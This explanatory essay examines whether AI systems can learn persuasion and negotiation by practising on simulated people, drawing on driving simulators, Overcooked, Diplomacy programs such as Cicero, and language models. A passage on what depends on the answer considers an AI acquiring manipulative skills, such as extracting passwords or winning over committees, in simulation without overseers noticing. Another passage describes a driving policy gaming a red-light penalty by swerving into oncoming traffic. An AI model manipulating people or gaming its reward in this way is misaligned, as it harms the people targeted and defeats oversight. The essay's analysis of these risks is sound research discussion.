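# The Circularity Objection to Training Social Skills in Simulation

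## The argument that a simulator of people must already contain the skill

The circularity objection is an argument against training an artificial intelligence (AI) system in social skills, such as persuading, negotiating or getting a decision through an institution, by having it practise on simulated people. People learn these skills largely by practice. Software can practise far more often than a person can if it has somebody to practise on, and simulated people seem an easy way to provide practice partners. According to the objection, this training cannot get started because a program that imitates people well enough to teach persuasion would need as much social understanding as persuasion itself does, so anyone able to make the program would have little use for the practice.

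Engineers who built conversational booking programs ran into this difficulty early. Liu and Lane (2017) remarked that building a reliable simulated user is "often as difficult as building a good dialog agent" in *Iterative Policy Learning in End-to-End Trainable Task-Oriented Neural Dialog Models*. Others have since made the same point about AI in general and about persuasion in particular.

### How practice in simulation works

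The method is reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to get as high a score as possible, without being told the right action. The program acts, the world responds, and a score comes back, either at once or many steps later. An algorithm then adjusts the program so that actions that led to high scores become more likely. The rule the program uses to choose its next action is called its policy, and learning means changing it. A simulator is a separate program that replaces the world in this process, taking the learner's action and returning what happens next.

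Suppose the target skill, the ability that practice is meant to produce, is persuading people to give blood. The learner writes an opening message. A social simulator, which produces people's responses to what the learner says or does, might reply that the person is afraid of needles. The learner answers, and the conversation continues for ten turns. The learner scores 1 if the simulated person books an appointment and 0 otherwise. Over many thousands of conversations, training shifts the learner's policy towards messages that tended to come before a booking. No real person has taken part, and whether the policy works on real people depends on how the simulator generated its replies.

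Recorded conversations cannot take the simulator's place. In their work on booking cinema tickets, *A User Simulator for Task-Completion Dialogues*, Li, Lipton and colleagues (2016) pointed out that reinforcement learners typically need interaction. A transcript contains replies only to what somebody said, not to what the learner would have said instead. Real people could reply to anything, but the learner may need a great many conversations, so Liu and Lane judged it impractical to start with real users. The usual remedy, as they describe it, is to train the system against a simulated user until it performs well enough to deploy.

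A chess simulator is exact because a program that applies the rules reproduces the whole game. A copy of the learner can play the other side, a method called self-play, which the company DeepMind used to train its program AlphaZero. A policy that wins in the simulator will therefore also win at real chess. Driving is different because there are other people on the road. *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge* (2023), a competition run by the robotaxi company Waymo, called for simulated road users that can respond to arbitrary behaviour by the car. Its organisers criticised older rule-based ones as "overly accommodating".

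Letting copies of the learner play the other drivers doesn't help much either. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) explains why. In a game where one side's gain is the other's loss, self-play is enough to produce strong play against any opponent. But drivers also have to coordinate on shared conventions, and a learner rewarded only for arriving safely may learn to arrive in reverse or on the wrong side of the road. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen, 2026) reports a similar case from training on a map of Tartu, Estonia. The simulator represented a red light as a line across the lane entering the junction and penalized crossing it. The policy learned to go around the line through the oncoming lane.

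Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, keep apart two quantities that people often run together. The reality gap is the difference between the simulated environment and the real one. The performance gap belongs to a particular policy π:

gap(π) = | S(π) − R(π) |

S(π) is the average total score that policy π earns in simulation, and R(π) is the average total it earns in reality. The sim-to-real gap relevant to the circularity objection is the difference, S(π) − R(π). If a policy persuaded 60 of 100 simulated people to give blood but only 35 of 100 real people, the gap would be 25 percentage points.

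A wider reality gap does not always mean a larger drop in performance with real people. In *AutoSim* (2026), a study of simulated search-engine users, the simulated users wrote 37.5 words a message and real ones 12.8. That difference is a reality gap, but it doesn't show how much worse a policy trained on the simulated users would do with real ones. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) came closer to measuring performance in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*. They had 451 people take the place of the simulated customers that developers use to test customer-service programs, and found that the simulated customers were too cooperative and made the programs look more successful than they were with people.

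### Why people are hard to put into a simulator

The journalist Timothy B. Lee made the general case against learning by simulation in *Why I'm skeptical simulation can enable superintelligence*, published in Understanding AI. He disputes the belief that self-play, which made chess programs better than every human player, will do the same for AI systems in other domains. A reader, Isaac King, had argued that the real world also follows simple deterministic rules, the laws of physics, so one could simulate it and train on the simulation. Lee agrees up to a point. OpenAI trained software in simulation to solve a Rubik's Cube with a robot hand, and the skill transferred to a real hand, with some caveats. Lee writes that a simulation need not be perfect, only good enough for the skill to transfer.

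Lee doubts that computers can simulate tasks involving other people. He argues that simulating a police officer directing traffic would require simulating the officer's brain as well as his body. Much of running a company or negotiating a contract is predicting what others will do, and Lee thinks this is far beyond present computers because brains are too complicated and there is too little data about what is inside people's heads. But a simulator only has to return the right response, which may not require modelling a brain in full, since drivers can read a police officer's signals without modelling his neurons. Lee's argument therefore depends mainly on the lack of data.

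Lee argues that simulation cannot replace real-world data, because an accurate simulator already depends on it. Waymo could build a good simulator because it had tens of millions of miles of real driving to check and correct it against. A government that wanted to simulate an invasion could not first hold practice invasions to collect such data. AI systems would therefore have to gather their data by the same slow methods as everyone else.

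His most pointed example is a rocket simulator. No one can simulate a rocket atom by atom, so the builders must decide what to leave out, which requires knowing how rockets fail. Someone may order a part that can't stand the heat, for example, or the fuel may slosh in its tank and throw the rocket off course. Engineers who understood these failures well enough to put them all in the simulator could probably just avoid them in the first prototype, and the simulator will lack any failure that nobody has thought of. Likewise, a designer who knows which remark will offend a customer can put that reaction into the simulator, but could equally well tell the learner not to make the remark.

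When Lee wrote his essay, Waymo's driverless service did not yet use freeways, and he judged that all its simulated practice had not made the software superhuman. He was too pessimistic about how good the driving would get. Waymo (2026) now gives a total of nearly 200 million fully autonomous miles, and Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) claims a more than tenfold reduction in crashes with serious injuries compared with human drivers, though both figures are the company's own. Waymo also no longer relies only on its own road data. Its new simulator builds on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model pretrained on a very large and varied set of videos, and can produce situations that the fleet never recorded. But Waymo still agrees with Lee that real data is necessary, and maintains that no amount of simulation can replicate the range of situations and reactions its cars meet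 when they drive themselves.

A reader commenting on the essay at Understanding AI took the argument further. The reader wrote that the only way to have a good world simulator for training an artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system with human-level ability across a wide range of tasks) would be to have another AGI first, which could gather the data and build the simulator. Balog and Zhai (2025) make a similar but narrower claim in *The Indispensable Role of User Simulation in the Pursuit of AGI*. They say that a perfect simulator of users, one that replicates human behaviour in every task and context, is probably as hard to make as AGI, but that a simulator can be useful without being perfect. The reader's claim is much stronger because it applies even to a simulator that is merely good.

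But the same reader then asked whether one language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to predict how it continues) could simulate the world for another, so that the second could try out actions in it. This would be like a role-playing game, in which the players can learn only as much as the game master's picture of the world allows. According to a later reply in the thread, a game master with imperfect information cannot pass on better knowledge than it has, but it may still let another system practise acting in different scenarios and think through the consequences. Another concern in the reply was that the game master might treat fiction as fact when a scenario is more common in films than in life.

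### Reading about people and acting on them

Nicholas Kees, who writes about AI safety, makes the case for social skills specifically. He observes that present AI systems get almost no practice in dealing directly with humans. They learn about people by reading text, or through reinforcement learning with scores derived from human preferences. He argues that such data could teach a system to predict what people might do, or what they believe and want, but not how to intervene in a social situation to bring about a particular change in someone. For example, a person who has read many novels about divorce may be able to predict how a quarrel will go without knowing how to stop it.

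Kees thinks a developer who wanted to train the active skill would have to hire a great many people or find a substitute that scales, such as practice in persuading other AI systems. He guesses that good data on persuasion would be extremely expensive and that no especially good substitute will turn up, so he is inclined to expect poor social skills even from very advanced systems. He calls this a naive guess and gives two ways it could be wrong. Better general intelligence might bring good social skills without much practice, or a system might become extraordinarily persuasive without especially good social skills, for instance because it knows more than the people it talks to.

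Developers commonly train a second model to give answers the preference scores that human raters would, and then train the language model to earn high scores. Balog and Zhai describe the scoring model as, in effect, a simulated user. On that reading, language models already get some simulated practice in pleasing people. But a score is a poor substitute for a reply, because it contains no objection to answer and no change of mind to follow.

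There is now evidence against the forecast itself. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 462*, a newsletter on AI research, reported four experiments, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people, in which AI systems were reliably more persuasive than expert humans on policy questions and charitable giving. If persuasion is the measure, present systems do not have poor social skills. But the researchers traced the advantage to the speed and quantity of information that the systems supplied, and experts they had coached could tie with an AI held to human speed and message length. That looks much like Kees's second alternative. The experiments measured how persuasive the systems were, whereas the circularity objection is about how a system could learn to be more persuasive.

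### The objection in premises

The pieces fit together as follows.

1. Practice on a social simulator produces the target skill only if messages that score well in the simulator also work on real people.
2. A learner in search of high scores will try messages that nobody has recorded, so the simulator must respond to those as people would.
3. A program can do this only if it contains, in some form, an account of how people react to attempts to influence them.
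4. Such an account is the greater part of the target skill, because whoever has it can run through the possible messages and pick the one that works.
5. The account can come only from a builder who already has it or from records of real people reacting to such attempts, and those records are what a learner would need in order to acquire the skill directly.
6. Only trials on real people can show that the account is right.

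The argument's conclusion is that building and checking a simulator good enough to teach the target skill takes either the skill itself or about as much experience of real people as learning the skill without a simulator would.

The first two premises are hard to dispute, but the first is weaker than it may look. It requires only that the skill transfer, which does not take a faithful copy. Aljalbout and colleagues note that a policy can carry over from an inexact simulator if it is robust to the differences. It is therefore unclear how full an account premise 3 requires, and how strong the conclusion is. The conclusion rules out simulated practice if read strictly, but a looser reading implies only that such practice does not save much.

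Premise 4 also conflicts with Kees's argument, although both support the sceptical side. He grants that text can teach a system forward prediction (estimating how a person will respond to a given message) but denies that this amounts to skill. If he is right, a simulator could make the predictions without having the skill, and premise 4 is false. But if premise 4 is true, a system that predicts well enough already has most of the skill, and his forecast of socially clumsy AI loses its main support. A sceptic has to choose between them or rely on premises 5 and 6 instead.

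### Four forms of the objection

Because the later premises can stand or fall separately, people who call simulated training circular may mean quite different things by it.

In the builder form of the argument, the obstacle is the limited knowledge of whoever makes the simulator. A father who rehearses his daughter for a school interview can ask only the questions he knows head teachers ask. Lee's rocket engineers and the people who wrote early simulated users face the same limit. Those simulated users started each conversation from a randomly chosen goal and then followed hand-written rules. *A Survey on Recent Advances and Challenges in Reinforcement Learning Methods* (2022), which covers programs that hold task-oriented conversations, notes that writing such rules takes extensive knowledge of the domain. Refuting this form would require a simulator that responds correctly in matters its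 builders did not understand, either because it learned them from records or because simple rules the builders did understand combined in ways they had not foreseen.

In the content form of the objection, the finished simulator must contain the skill, however it was made. Someone who wants to practise French conversation needs a partner who speaks French, and the partner's half of the conversation already displays the ability the learner wants. Refuting this form requires a system that responds realistically to persuasion but is itself a poor persuader, and a learner that practises on it and then persuades real people better than the system could. Without the comparison on real people, a sceptic could reply that the learner had only found what the simulator already contained.

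The data form of the objection holds that anyone with enough data to build the simulator could learn the skill from that data directly. For example, an employee who wants to rehearse asking a particular manager for a raise could build a fair imitation of her from a few dozen earlier requests and her answers, but the employee could also learn what works by reading them. One way to rebut this is to show that plentiful records, made for other purposes, are enough to build the simulator. Another is to show that a fixed amount of real experience yields more skill when it is used to build or train a simulator than when the learner studies it directly.

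Cornelisse and colleagues demonstrated the second kind for driving. They combined 30 minutes of recorded human driving with about 60 years of simulated self-play. The resulting policy caused a collision in 0.7% of test scenarios with recorded human traffic, compared with 2.1% for self-play without human data and 1.6% for a system trained mainly by imitating 52 days of human driving. The human drivers in this test were replayed recordings that could not react to the car, whereas a comparable result for persuasion would require testing with people who can respond.

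The checking form of the objection can stand even if all the others fail, because success in a simulator does not show that a program will succeed with people. *Neural Approaches to Conversational AI* (2018) reports that policies fitted too closely to one simulated user often work badly with another simulated user or with people. The simulator's score does not reveal this problem, because the same error that misled the policy in training also raises its score. Liu and Lane, for example, reported how often their trained program completed its task in simulated conversations, which is evidence about its performance with simulated users. An answer to the checking form would have to provide a test that needs no new trials with people, such as a comparison with real conversations withheld from training, and show that it reliably predicts performance with people. A weaker answer would be that the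 trials are needed but few.

### What depends on the answer

If the objection holds, an AI system would have to practice on real people to learn dangerous social skills, such as talking employees out of their passwords or winning over a committee one member at a time. That would be slow, because a conversation takes minutes and a working relationship takes months, and developers can't speed these up by buying more computers. It would also be hard to hide, because the system's first attempts would be its worst, and clumsy manipulation prompts complaints and leaves messages that investigators can read. Developers and regulators would have some chance of noticing the skill while it was still poor.

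If the objection fails, a model could learn a social skill entirely on a company's own machines and have it fully developed before it first dealt with a real person. It would also be a mistake to infer that a model cannot manipulate people from the fact that it has never practised on them. A developer who relies on that inference in a safety assessment is assuming that at least one of the four forms of the objection is true, and ought to say which.

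## Predicting a reply and choosing what to say are different abilities

The content form of the objection holds that a simulator must already have the skill it teaches. This is less convincing for persuasion than for conversational French. A salesman can learn from a shopper who leaves when he talks about discounts and stays when he talks about the guarantee, even if she could not sell anything herself. A simulator of her would only have to leave or stay when she would.

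But Premise 4 implies that predicting the shopper's reactions is already most of the skill of selling to her. How true that is depends on what it takes to use those predictions to choose what to say.

### How search turns predictions into a policy

Let h stand for the conversation so far, m for a message the learner might send and r for the listener's reply. Forward prediction gives the probability of each reply:

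p(r | h, m)

A simulator produces a reply by drawing one at random according to these probabilities. It does this for any message, good or bad, and nothing in it favours one message over another. Choosing is the job of the policy, and the best policy picks the message with the highest expected success:

π(h) = argmax over m of Σ p(r | h, m) × V(h, m, r)

The sum runs over all possible replies, and "argmax over m" means the message for which the sum is largest. V(h, m, r) is the chance that the conversation ends in success after the reply r, if the learner keeps choosing well. Once the conversation has ended, V is 1 for success and 0 for failure. Before that, a program can find V by applying the same formula to the next turn, and so on to the end. This search requires the predictions, a definition of success and computing time, but no advice about what to say.

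Suppose a caller asks people to give blood, and 60% of the people on the list are busy while 40% doubt that anyone needs their blood. The caller can use message A, which stresses that the visit takes half an hour, message B, which explains what hospitals do with the blood, or message C, which does a little of each. The simulator contains the following chances of agreement, from which anyone can calculate the average in the last column.

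| Message | Busy listener | Sceptical listener | Average over all listeners |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.38 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.42 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.40 |

The best single message is B, with 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.42. A hasty caller might choose A, the worst of the three, because most listeners are busy.

Suppose the caller can also ask what is keeping the person from giving blood. Assume that asking does no harm and that the answer always reveals the listener's type. The question never wins an agreement by itself, so a program that looks only one message ahead values it at 0. A program that looks two messages ahead can follow the question with A for a busy listener, who agrees with probability 0.5, and with B for a sceptical one, who agrees with probability 0.6. Asking first therefore wins agreement with probability 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.54, which gives 12 more agreements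 per hundred calls than B alone. Even if some listeners of both types hung up when asked, asking first would still beat B as long as fewer than about 22% did so.

The simulator contains the shares of the two types, their reactions to three messages and their answers to one question, but not the rule "ask first". Its builder has to get the shares, reactions and answers right, but needn't have noticed that good persuaders find out what the problem is before they argue.

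A defender of the objection could say that the simulator contained the advice all along, because the advice follows from the numbers. That is true only in the sense that the rules of chess contain every winning game. Deriving the advice takes arithmetic, but no further understanding of people. So premise 4 is right that accurate predictions are a large part of the skill, but a computer can supply the rest. This also bears on Kees's argument that text teaches a system to predict people and not to influence them. He is right that the two differ, but search may be enough to get from prediction to influence without any practice on real people, provided that the predictions also cover what would happen if the learner itself spoke.

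If a caller had ten plausible messages at every turn and listeners had ten kinds of reply, a conversation of ten turns could go in 10<sup>20</sup> ways. A program can't try them all, so it must also learn which ones are worth trying, as game-playing programs have done.

### Chess, where the rules are complete

AlphaZero started with only the rules of chess, which contain no guidance on how to play well. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and it uses search to play out those moves in a copy of the game. The search usually finds a better move than the network's first suggestion. Training then makes the network more likely to suggest the moves found by search and better at predicting who will win. The improved network makes the next search stronger, and because AlphaZero plays against a copy of itself, its opponent improves at the same rate.

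AlphaZero became stronger than the other leading programs in chess, shogi (a Japanese relative of chess) and Go, all by self-play, according to *Learning to Play* (2026), a text on reinforcement learning in games. Go is the clearest case, because no scientist had managed to write down successful rules of thumb for it, so the skill was in neither the simulator nor its builders. AlphaZero had learned through practice which positions to search, and didn't depend on searching more of them. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports that it searched 80,000 chess positions a second, against 70 million for the rival program Stockfish.

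The content form therefore fails as a general claim about simulators. A sceptic about social skills can still answer that people are nothing like chess. One important difference is that AlphaZero can do without a model of human players. Its simulator doesn't include one, since the rules of chess don't determine which move an opponent will choose. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) explains why AlphaZero doesn't need one. In a balanced, purely competitive two-player game, self-play can find a policy that does not lose on average against any opponent.

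That guarantee disappears when the players have to cooperate. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with two small games. In the competitive game, the program plans for the worst and makes a move that should bring it 3 points, but it gets 7 because its human opponent makes a mistake. In the cooperative game, the program makes the move that would bring both players 8 points if the human responded sensibly, but the human makes a mistake and they get 1, the worst result in the game. To choose well in the cooperative game, the program has to predict what people really do, including their mistakes.

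People also follow conventions that the rules of a game don't determine, most plainly in language. Bakhtin and colleagues note that programs left to invent their own language by self-play would almost certainly not arrive at English. And a chess player can see the whole board, whereas the caller in the example had to ask to find out who was busy. A simulator of people needs a source for all this. Between 2019 and 2022, several groups built simulated partners for cooperative games, trained learners with them, and tested those learners with people, so their results show how good the simulated partners had to be.

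### Cooking with imitated people

Carroll and colleagues used a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two cooks share a small kitchen and a single score, and they cannot talk. They put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it on a dish and deliver it for 20 points. Most of the difficulty is in keeping out of each other's way and guessing what the other cook will do next.

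The researchers recorded about 16 two-person games in each of five kitchens. They used half of the recordings to train an imitation, a program that predicts which of six actions a person would take next. They then made the imitation part of the environment and trained a learner by reinforcement to score as highly as possible alongside it. For comparison, they trained other learners by self-play or in a group of AI agents that practised with one another. Finally, they had 60 people each play all five kitchens with one kind of learner.

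The learner that had practised with the imitated cook scored higher with people than the others in three kitchens, and about as high as the best of them in the remaining two. In some kitchens, a person paired with this learner did significantly better than two people together.

The imitation cook had limited skill. It sometimes walked into its partner repeatedly, so the researchers added a rule that made it take a random action after three steps in the same place. Two copies of it scored about as well as two average people in three of the kitchens and much worse in the other two. In simulated tests with a second imitation, made from the other half of the recordings, the learner was generally a better teammate than the imitation it had practised with. The researchers did not pair the first imitation with real people. They inferred that the learner would have done better there too, reasoning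 that an imitation rarely outdoes the people it copies. The inference is reasonable, but it leaves a small gap in the evidence for the one comparison that the content form of the objection calls for.

In one ring-shaped kitchen, two cooks going opposite ways collide. Learners trained by self-play tended to keep to one direction, colliding with the person until the person gave way. The learner trained with the imitated cook kept to its own route when it was fetching a soup, but tended to follow the person's choice when carrying onions. Nobody had written such a rule into the imitation, which only predicted the next step. The learner arrived at this behavior, like the caller's question, by looking for a high score among the predicted reactions.

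Carroll and colleagues considered another explanation for their result. The cook that imitated people behaved more erratically than a trained program, so the learner may have benefited from experiencing a wider range of situations rather than from the cook's likeness to people. They thought this unlikely but could not rule it out.

Two years later, Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) showed in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* that practising with varied AI partners could prepare a learner to work with people, without using any recordings of people. They trained 32 cooks by self-play from different random starting points and kept three versions of each: untrained, half trained and fully trained. A new learner then practised with these 96 unchanging partners. In games with 114 participants, it delivered more soups than learners trained by self-play, in a group of AI agents or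 with imitations of people. The participants also preferred it as a partner, though only narrowly over the learner trained with imitations of people.

The learner needed the incompetent partners. When the researchers kept only the fully trained cooks in the pool, its deliveries per game fell from 10.6 to 4.7 with a program imitating a person, and from 8.6 to 1.0 with an untrained program. Its results with real people also dropped sharply. One likely reason is that people in these games spent much of their time standing still, which expert programs hardly ever do when practising with each other. Two-thirds of the partners in the full pool were weaker than the learner by design. The rest were experts at playing with copies of themselves, but learners trained with copies of themselves got the lowest scores of all with people. The new learner thus became good at working with people by practising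 with partners who were bad at it, which is about as direct a counterexample to the content form as a game can give.

This does not show that human data is unnecessary. The rival trained with imitations of people had little human data to learn from, since Strouse and colleagues recorded only five games per kitchen and set half of that data aside for testing. More importantly, the kitchens are simple enough for random variation to produce most of what people do in them. A cook can go round a ring in only two directions and has at most two pots to choose from. Strouse and colleagues found little gain from enlarging the pool beyond 32 cooks, but they warn that a more complex game might require an unrealistically large pool.

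Later work found failures even in the cooking game. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a version with both onions and tomatoes, in which a person who dislikes onions collects only tomatoes. A learner trained by the method of Strouse and colleagues added onions anyway, which ruined the soup. All its practice partners had been trained to get the highest score, so none of them had preferences of this kind. The paper proposes including partners that do, even when their preferences lower the score. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) takes a related approach, training the learner on a set of deliberately different conventions. In a test with 25 people, the resulting program was the only one of four whose score in one kitchen exceeded the average that people reached with an expert human partner, though the margin was barely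 significant.

Variety helps only to the extent that it includes what people do. It would help little with a conversation about giving blood, because random variation among untrained programs will never produce one that responds like somebody who is afraid of needles.

### Diplomacy, where players need allies

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players fight for control of Europe. A player wins by holding 18 of the 34 supply centres. Everybody writes down orders at the same time, and an attack often fails unless a neighbour supports it. The neighbour's order must match the attack exactly, so two players with sensible plans can still fail if the plans differ. In the "no-press" version, players may not talk and have to read each other's intentions from their moves.

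Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, trained a program called DORA entirely by self-play. They first tried it on a two-player variant of Diplomacy, France against Austria, where one side's gain is the other's loss. DORA beat top human players in this variant, averaging a score of 87% over 26 games, or 78% after a statistical correction for luck.

The results were different in the full seven-player game, where equally good players can each expect a score of 14.3%. One DORA among six copies of SearchBot, an earlier program built on records of human games, scored 11.0%, while one SearchBot among six DORAs scored 1.1%. DORA was evidently strong among its own copies, which shared its habits, and mediocre among other players. A second DORA, trained in the same way from a different random start, did not share those habits either, and each of the two scored between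 3% and 8% among six copies of the other. Copies of the learner had simulated opponents well in the two-player game, but in the seven-player game, training with them led DORA to expect support that other players would not give.

The opponents in these seven-player games were all programs. In 2022 the group tested the same question with human players, in a tournament of 200 games with 62 participants. Every game had one program and six people, who knew that a program was playing but not which player it was. The results below are for three of the four programs, each of which played 50 games. The ranking includes the 43 entrants, human or program, who played at least five games.

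| Program | Practice partners | Average score (± standard error) | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| DORA | Copies of itself, without human data | 13% ± 3 | 32 |
| BRBot | Imitated people | 23% ± 4 | 6 |
| Diplodocus-High | Copies of itself, kept close to human play | 27% ± 4 | 1 |

BRBot was trained much like the learner in the Overcooked study. Its training opponents only imitated people, and such imitations are poor players. *No Press Diplomacy* (Paquette, Lu and colleagues, 2019) introduced an early one, DipNet, trained on more than 150,000 human games. One DipNet playing against six SearchBots scored 0.8%. Bakhtin and colleagues note that imitations tend to play worse than the people they copy, in chess and Go as well as in Diplomacy. Although BRBot practised against players clearly weaker than itself, its skill carried over to real people, and it finished above all but three of the 39 in the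 ranking.

Diplodocus improves on this recipe by making the simulated players less foolish. An imitation copies people's habits but also blunders in ways that people would not, and a learner may come to count on the blunders. In Diplodocus's training, each simulated player i therefore tries to maximise

U = u(π) − λ × D(π, τ)

Here u(π) is player i's expected score from policy π, τ is the imitation of human play, and D measures how far π departs from τ. λ sets how strongly departures are penalized, so a player with a large λ follows the imitation and one with a small λ plays to win. During training, the program draws λ at random from a range so that it encounters different kinds of players. In actual play, it uses a low λ for itself and models the other players as staying closer to human play.

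The tournament's standard errors of four points are too large to show that Diplodocus is better than BRBot, as its makers acknowledge. The difference was wider in games among programs, at 28% against 18%. The tournament does support the claim that human records were useful. Even a program that started by imitating human play drifted away from human conventions in self-play when nothing kept it close to them. The driving study by Cornelisse and colleagues supports the same conclusion.

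### Cicero and the limits of planned talk

None of these programs communicated in words. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) describes one that did, Cicero, which played the full game with private written negotiations. Cicero separates prediction from choice. Its planning module estimates from the board and the messages how every other player is likely to move, then picks the move that does best against those estimates. A language model, further trained on messages from 40,408 human games, turns the plan into a proposal to another player. Cicero played 40 games in an online league against 82 opponents who did not know they were playing with a program. Its average score was 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for its opponents.

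Bakhtin and colleagues point out that a language model trained only to imitate the recorded messages would not have learned to write better ones. Experts rated 21% of messages as notably good when the model had only the conversation, 29% when it also had the state of the board, and 37% when it had the plan as well. Cicero also searched over messages to a small extent. It estimated how each candidate message would change what the other players did, and discarded those that would leave it worse off. In 127 test situations, experts preferred the messages it kept to the ones it discarded 62% of the time, slightly better than chance.

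Any simulator trained on conversations can make false predictions, because what people write in the training records reflects what they already mean to do. A player who has decided to help a neighbour will chat amiably with him first, and a model may learn that amiable chat produces help. It will then predict help for anyone who chats amiably, including a learner whom nobody has decided to help. Bakhtin and colleagues found that a model trained only to imitate players learned false connections between messages and moves. They addressed this with the same kind of formula as in Diplodocus, so that Cicero's predictions reflected both human habit and players' own interests.

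Cicero is weaker evidence about practice than its score may suggest. Its makers judged that simulating conversations during training would take an extremely large amount of computation, so the self-play covered only moves. Cicero practiced with copies of itself that were held close to human play, so its partners were neither much weaker nor much stronger than it was. It negotiated well, but it had not learned to negotiate by talking to simulated people. It also considered only how messages would affect the current turn, not how they might affect a relationship over the whole game. Its plans consisted of moves on the board, so it had little control over whether to ask a question or reveal information. It could write questions because people in the records had written them, but it could not decide to ask one to get the answer. Its planner therefore could not have found the caller's best policy,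 even though Cicero had a good model of the people it was talking to.

### Which replies have to be right

A simulator need not have the skill it teaches, but it must respond correctly to the moves that the skill uses. This is still demanding for some skills, such as bargaining, where the other side bargains too. A seller who practises on a simulated buyer with no patience will learn to hold out for prices that an experienced buyer would refuse, so the simulated buyer needs some bargaining skill of its own. The content form of the objection therefore partly applies to bargaining. But the builder does not have to supply the skill in advance, because the simulated buyer can improve by practising with the seller, with human records used to keep both recognisably human. Diplodocus and its copies improved in much the same way.

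In other cases the simulator can be badly wrong without doing harm. Suppose the blood-donation simulator put message C at 0.49 for all listeners when the true figure is 0.40. The caller would still ask first and then use A or B, never C.

The simulator can be right about all three messages and still teach a harmful habit because it gets one answer to the question wrong. Suppose that real sceptics, to be polite, also claim to be busy. The simulator still predicts 0.54, but the caller now sends A to everybody and gets 0.38, which is worse than sending B without asking anything. The imitated cooks had a similar fault. Real people learned their partner's habits during a game and worked around them, but the imitation never changed, so the learner could not discover that it could rely on people to adapt.

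A builder cannot easily check the important replies beforehand, because the search determines which replies are important. Nobody had a reason to care how listeners answer the question until a program had searched two messages ahead. If the callers whose conversations went into the simulator seldom asked that question, the simulator will have few real answers to draw on. A simulator of people therefore has to be right about many things its builder never thought to check, which requires a much wider record of human behaviour than the conversations of people practising the same skill.

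## How language models trained on text come to simulate people

Text is the widest record of human behaviour that anyone has collected. In the opinion paper *From Tokens to States*, Dubois (2026) estimates that the internet text available for training amounts to about 10<sup>13</sup> tokens, the words and pieces of words that a language model handles one at a time. Most people wrote this text for purposes of their own, such as selling a car or complaining about a landlord. If a model can learn how people respond by predicting what they wrote, nobody has to write down how people work. This is the main answer to the builder form of the objection, which assumes that a simulator can respond correctly only in matters its builder understands.

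### Why predicting words rewards a model of the writer

A language model takes a passage up to some point and gives a probability to every token that could come next. Training then compares these probabilities with the token the writer used. If x is that token and c is the text before it, the penalty is

−log₂ p(x | c)

If the model gives the right token a probability of 1, the penalty is 0. A probability of 1/2 gives a penalty of 1, and 1/1000 gives a penalty of about 10. An algorithm repeatedly adjusts the model to lower the average penalty.

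Suppose a message board asks its members to give blood. Half of them dislike needles, and 90% of those answer no, compared with 10% of the others, so half of all answers are no. A model that uses only the question can do no better than give each answer a probability of 1/2, for a penalty of 1 per answer. Now suppose earlier posts always reveal who dislikes needles, for example because the writer left the room when the vet injected the dog. A model that uses this connection can give the more likely answer a probability of 0.9, which lowers its average penalty to 0.47. Training favours the second model because it predicts better, even though no programmer has mentioned needles. It predicts better because it contains something like a judgement about the person writing.

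The same holds for anything about writers that affects their words, including their mood, what they know and what they want from the reader. There is evidence that a network can find such hidden causes. Dubois cites OthelloGPT, a small model trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. Researchers could read the position of every piece from the model's internal activity with more than 99% accuracy. People are a harder case because their words don't determine what they think, whereas the moves in Othello completely determine the board.

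To simulate someone, a program draws the next token according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. If the text begins with a nervous donor's posts, a nervous donor's answer is likely to follow. A different beginning produces a different person. The model is therefore more like a rule for producing many simulated people than like any one of them. Some writers on AI safety compare it to the laws of physics, which also produce different events from different starting conditions.

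A language model learns to predict both sides of a conversation in the same way. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, explains that a model trained on alternating actions and observations learns both a policy and a world model, which predicts what follows an action. A model trained on transcripts of calls asking people to donate blood learns to imitate the recorded callers by predicting their lines and to simulate listeners by predicting the replies. A learner can practise on the simulated listeners without copying the callers, whose technique may have been poor.

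### Whether prediction stops at the writer's ability

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI, argues in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* that predicting human text can take more ability than writing it, so a model trained on that text isn't necessarily limited to what its writers understood. One of his examples is a list in which each line gives the product of two prime numbers, followed by the primes. The writer can pick 89 and 97 and multiply them to get 8,633. A model that reads from left to right sees 8,633 first and has to factor it to predict the 89. If the primes are several hundred digits long, a computer can still write the line in an instant, but no known method can recover the primes from the product in a reasonable time. Similarly, if a woman turns down a blood drive because her brother once fainted at one, she already knows her reason, but a model has to work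 it out from whatever else she wrote.

Under the training objective, a better understanding of people would keep lowering the penalty beyond the level any human writer has reached. The argument is sound to that extent, but it doesn't establish that a trained model will reach that level. When predicting the digits of a very long product, a model will spread its probabilities over many possible digits and incur the penalty, and training will improve it where improvement is easier. Scott Alexander argues in *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* that people are predictors too, in the sense that brains predict their next sensations. Performance on that task could also exceed human level, since a perfect predictor would foresee tomorrow's weather and the next throw of the dice, yet human brains have stayed at human level.

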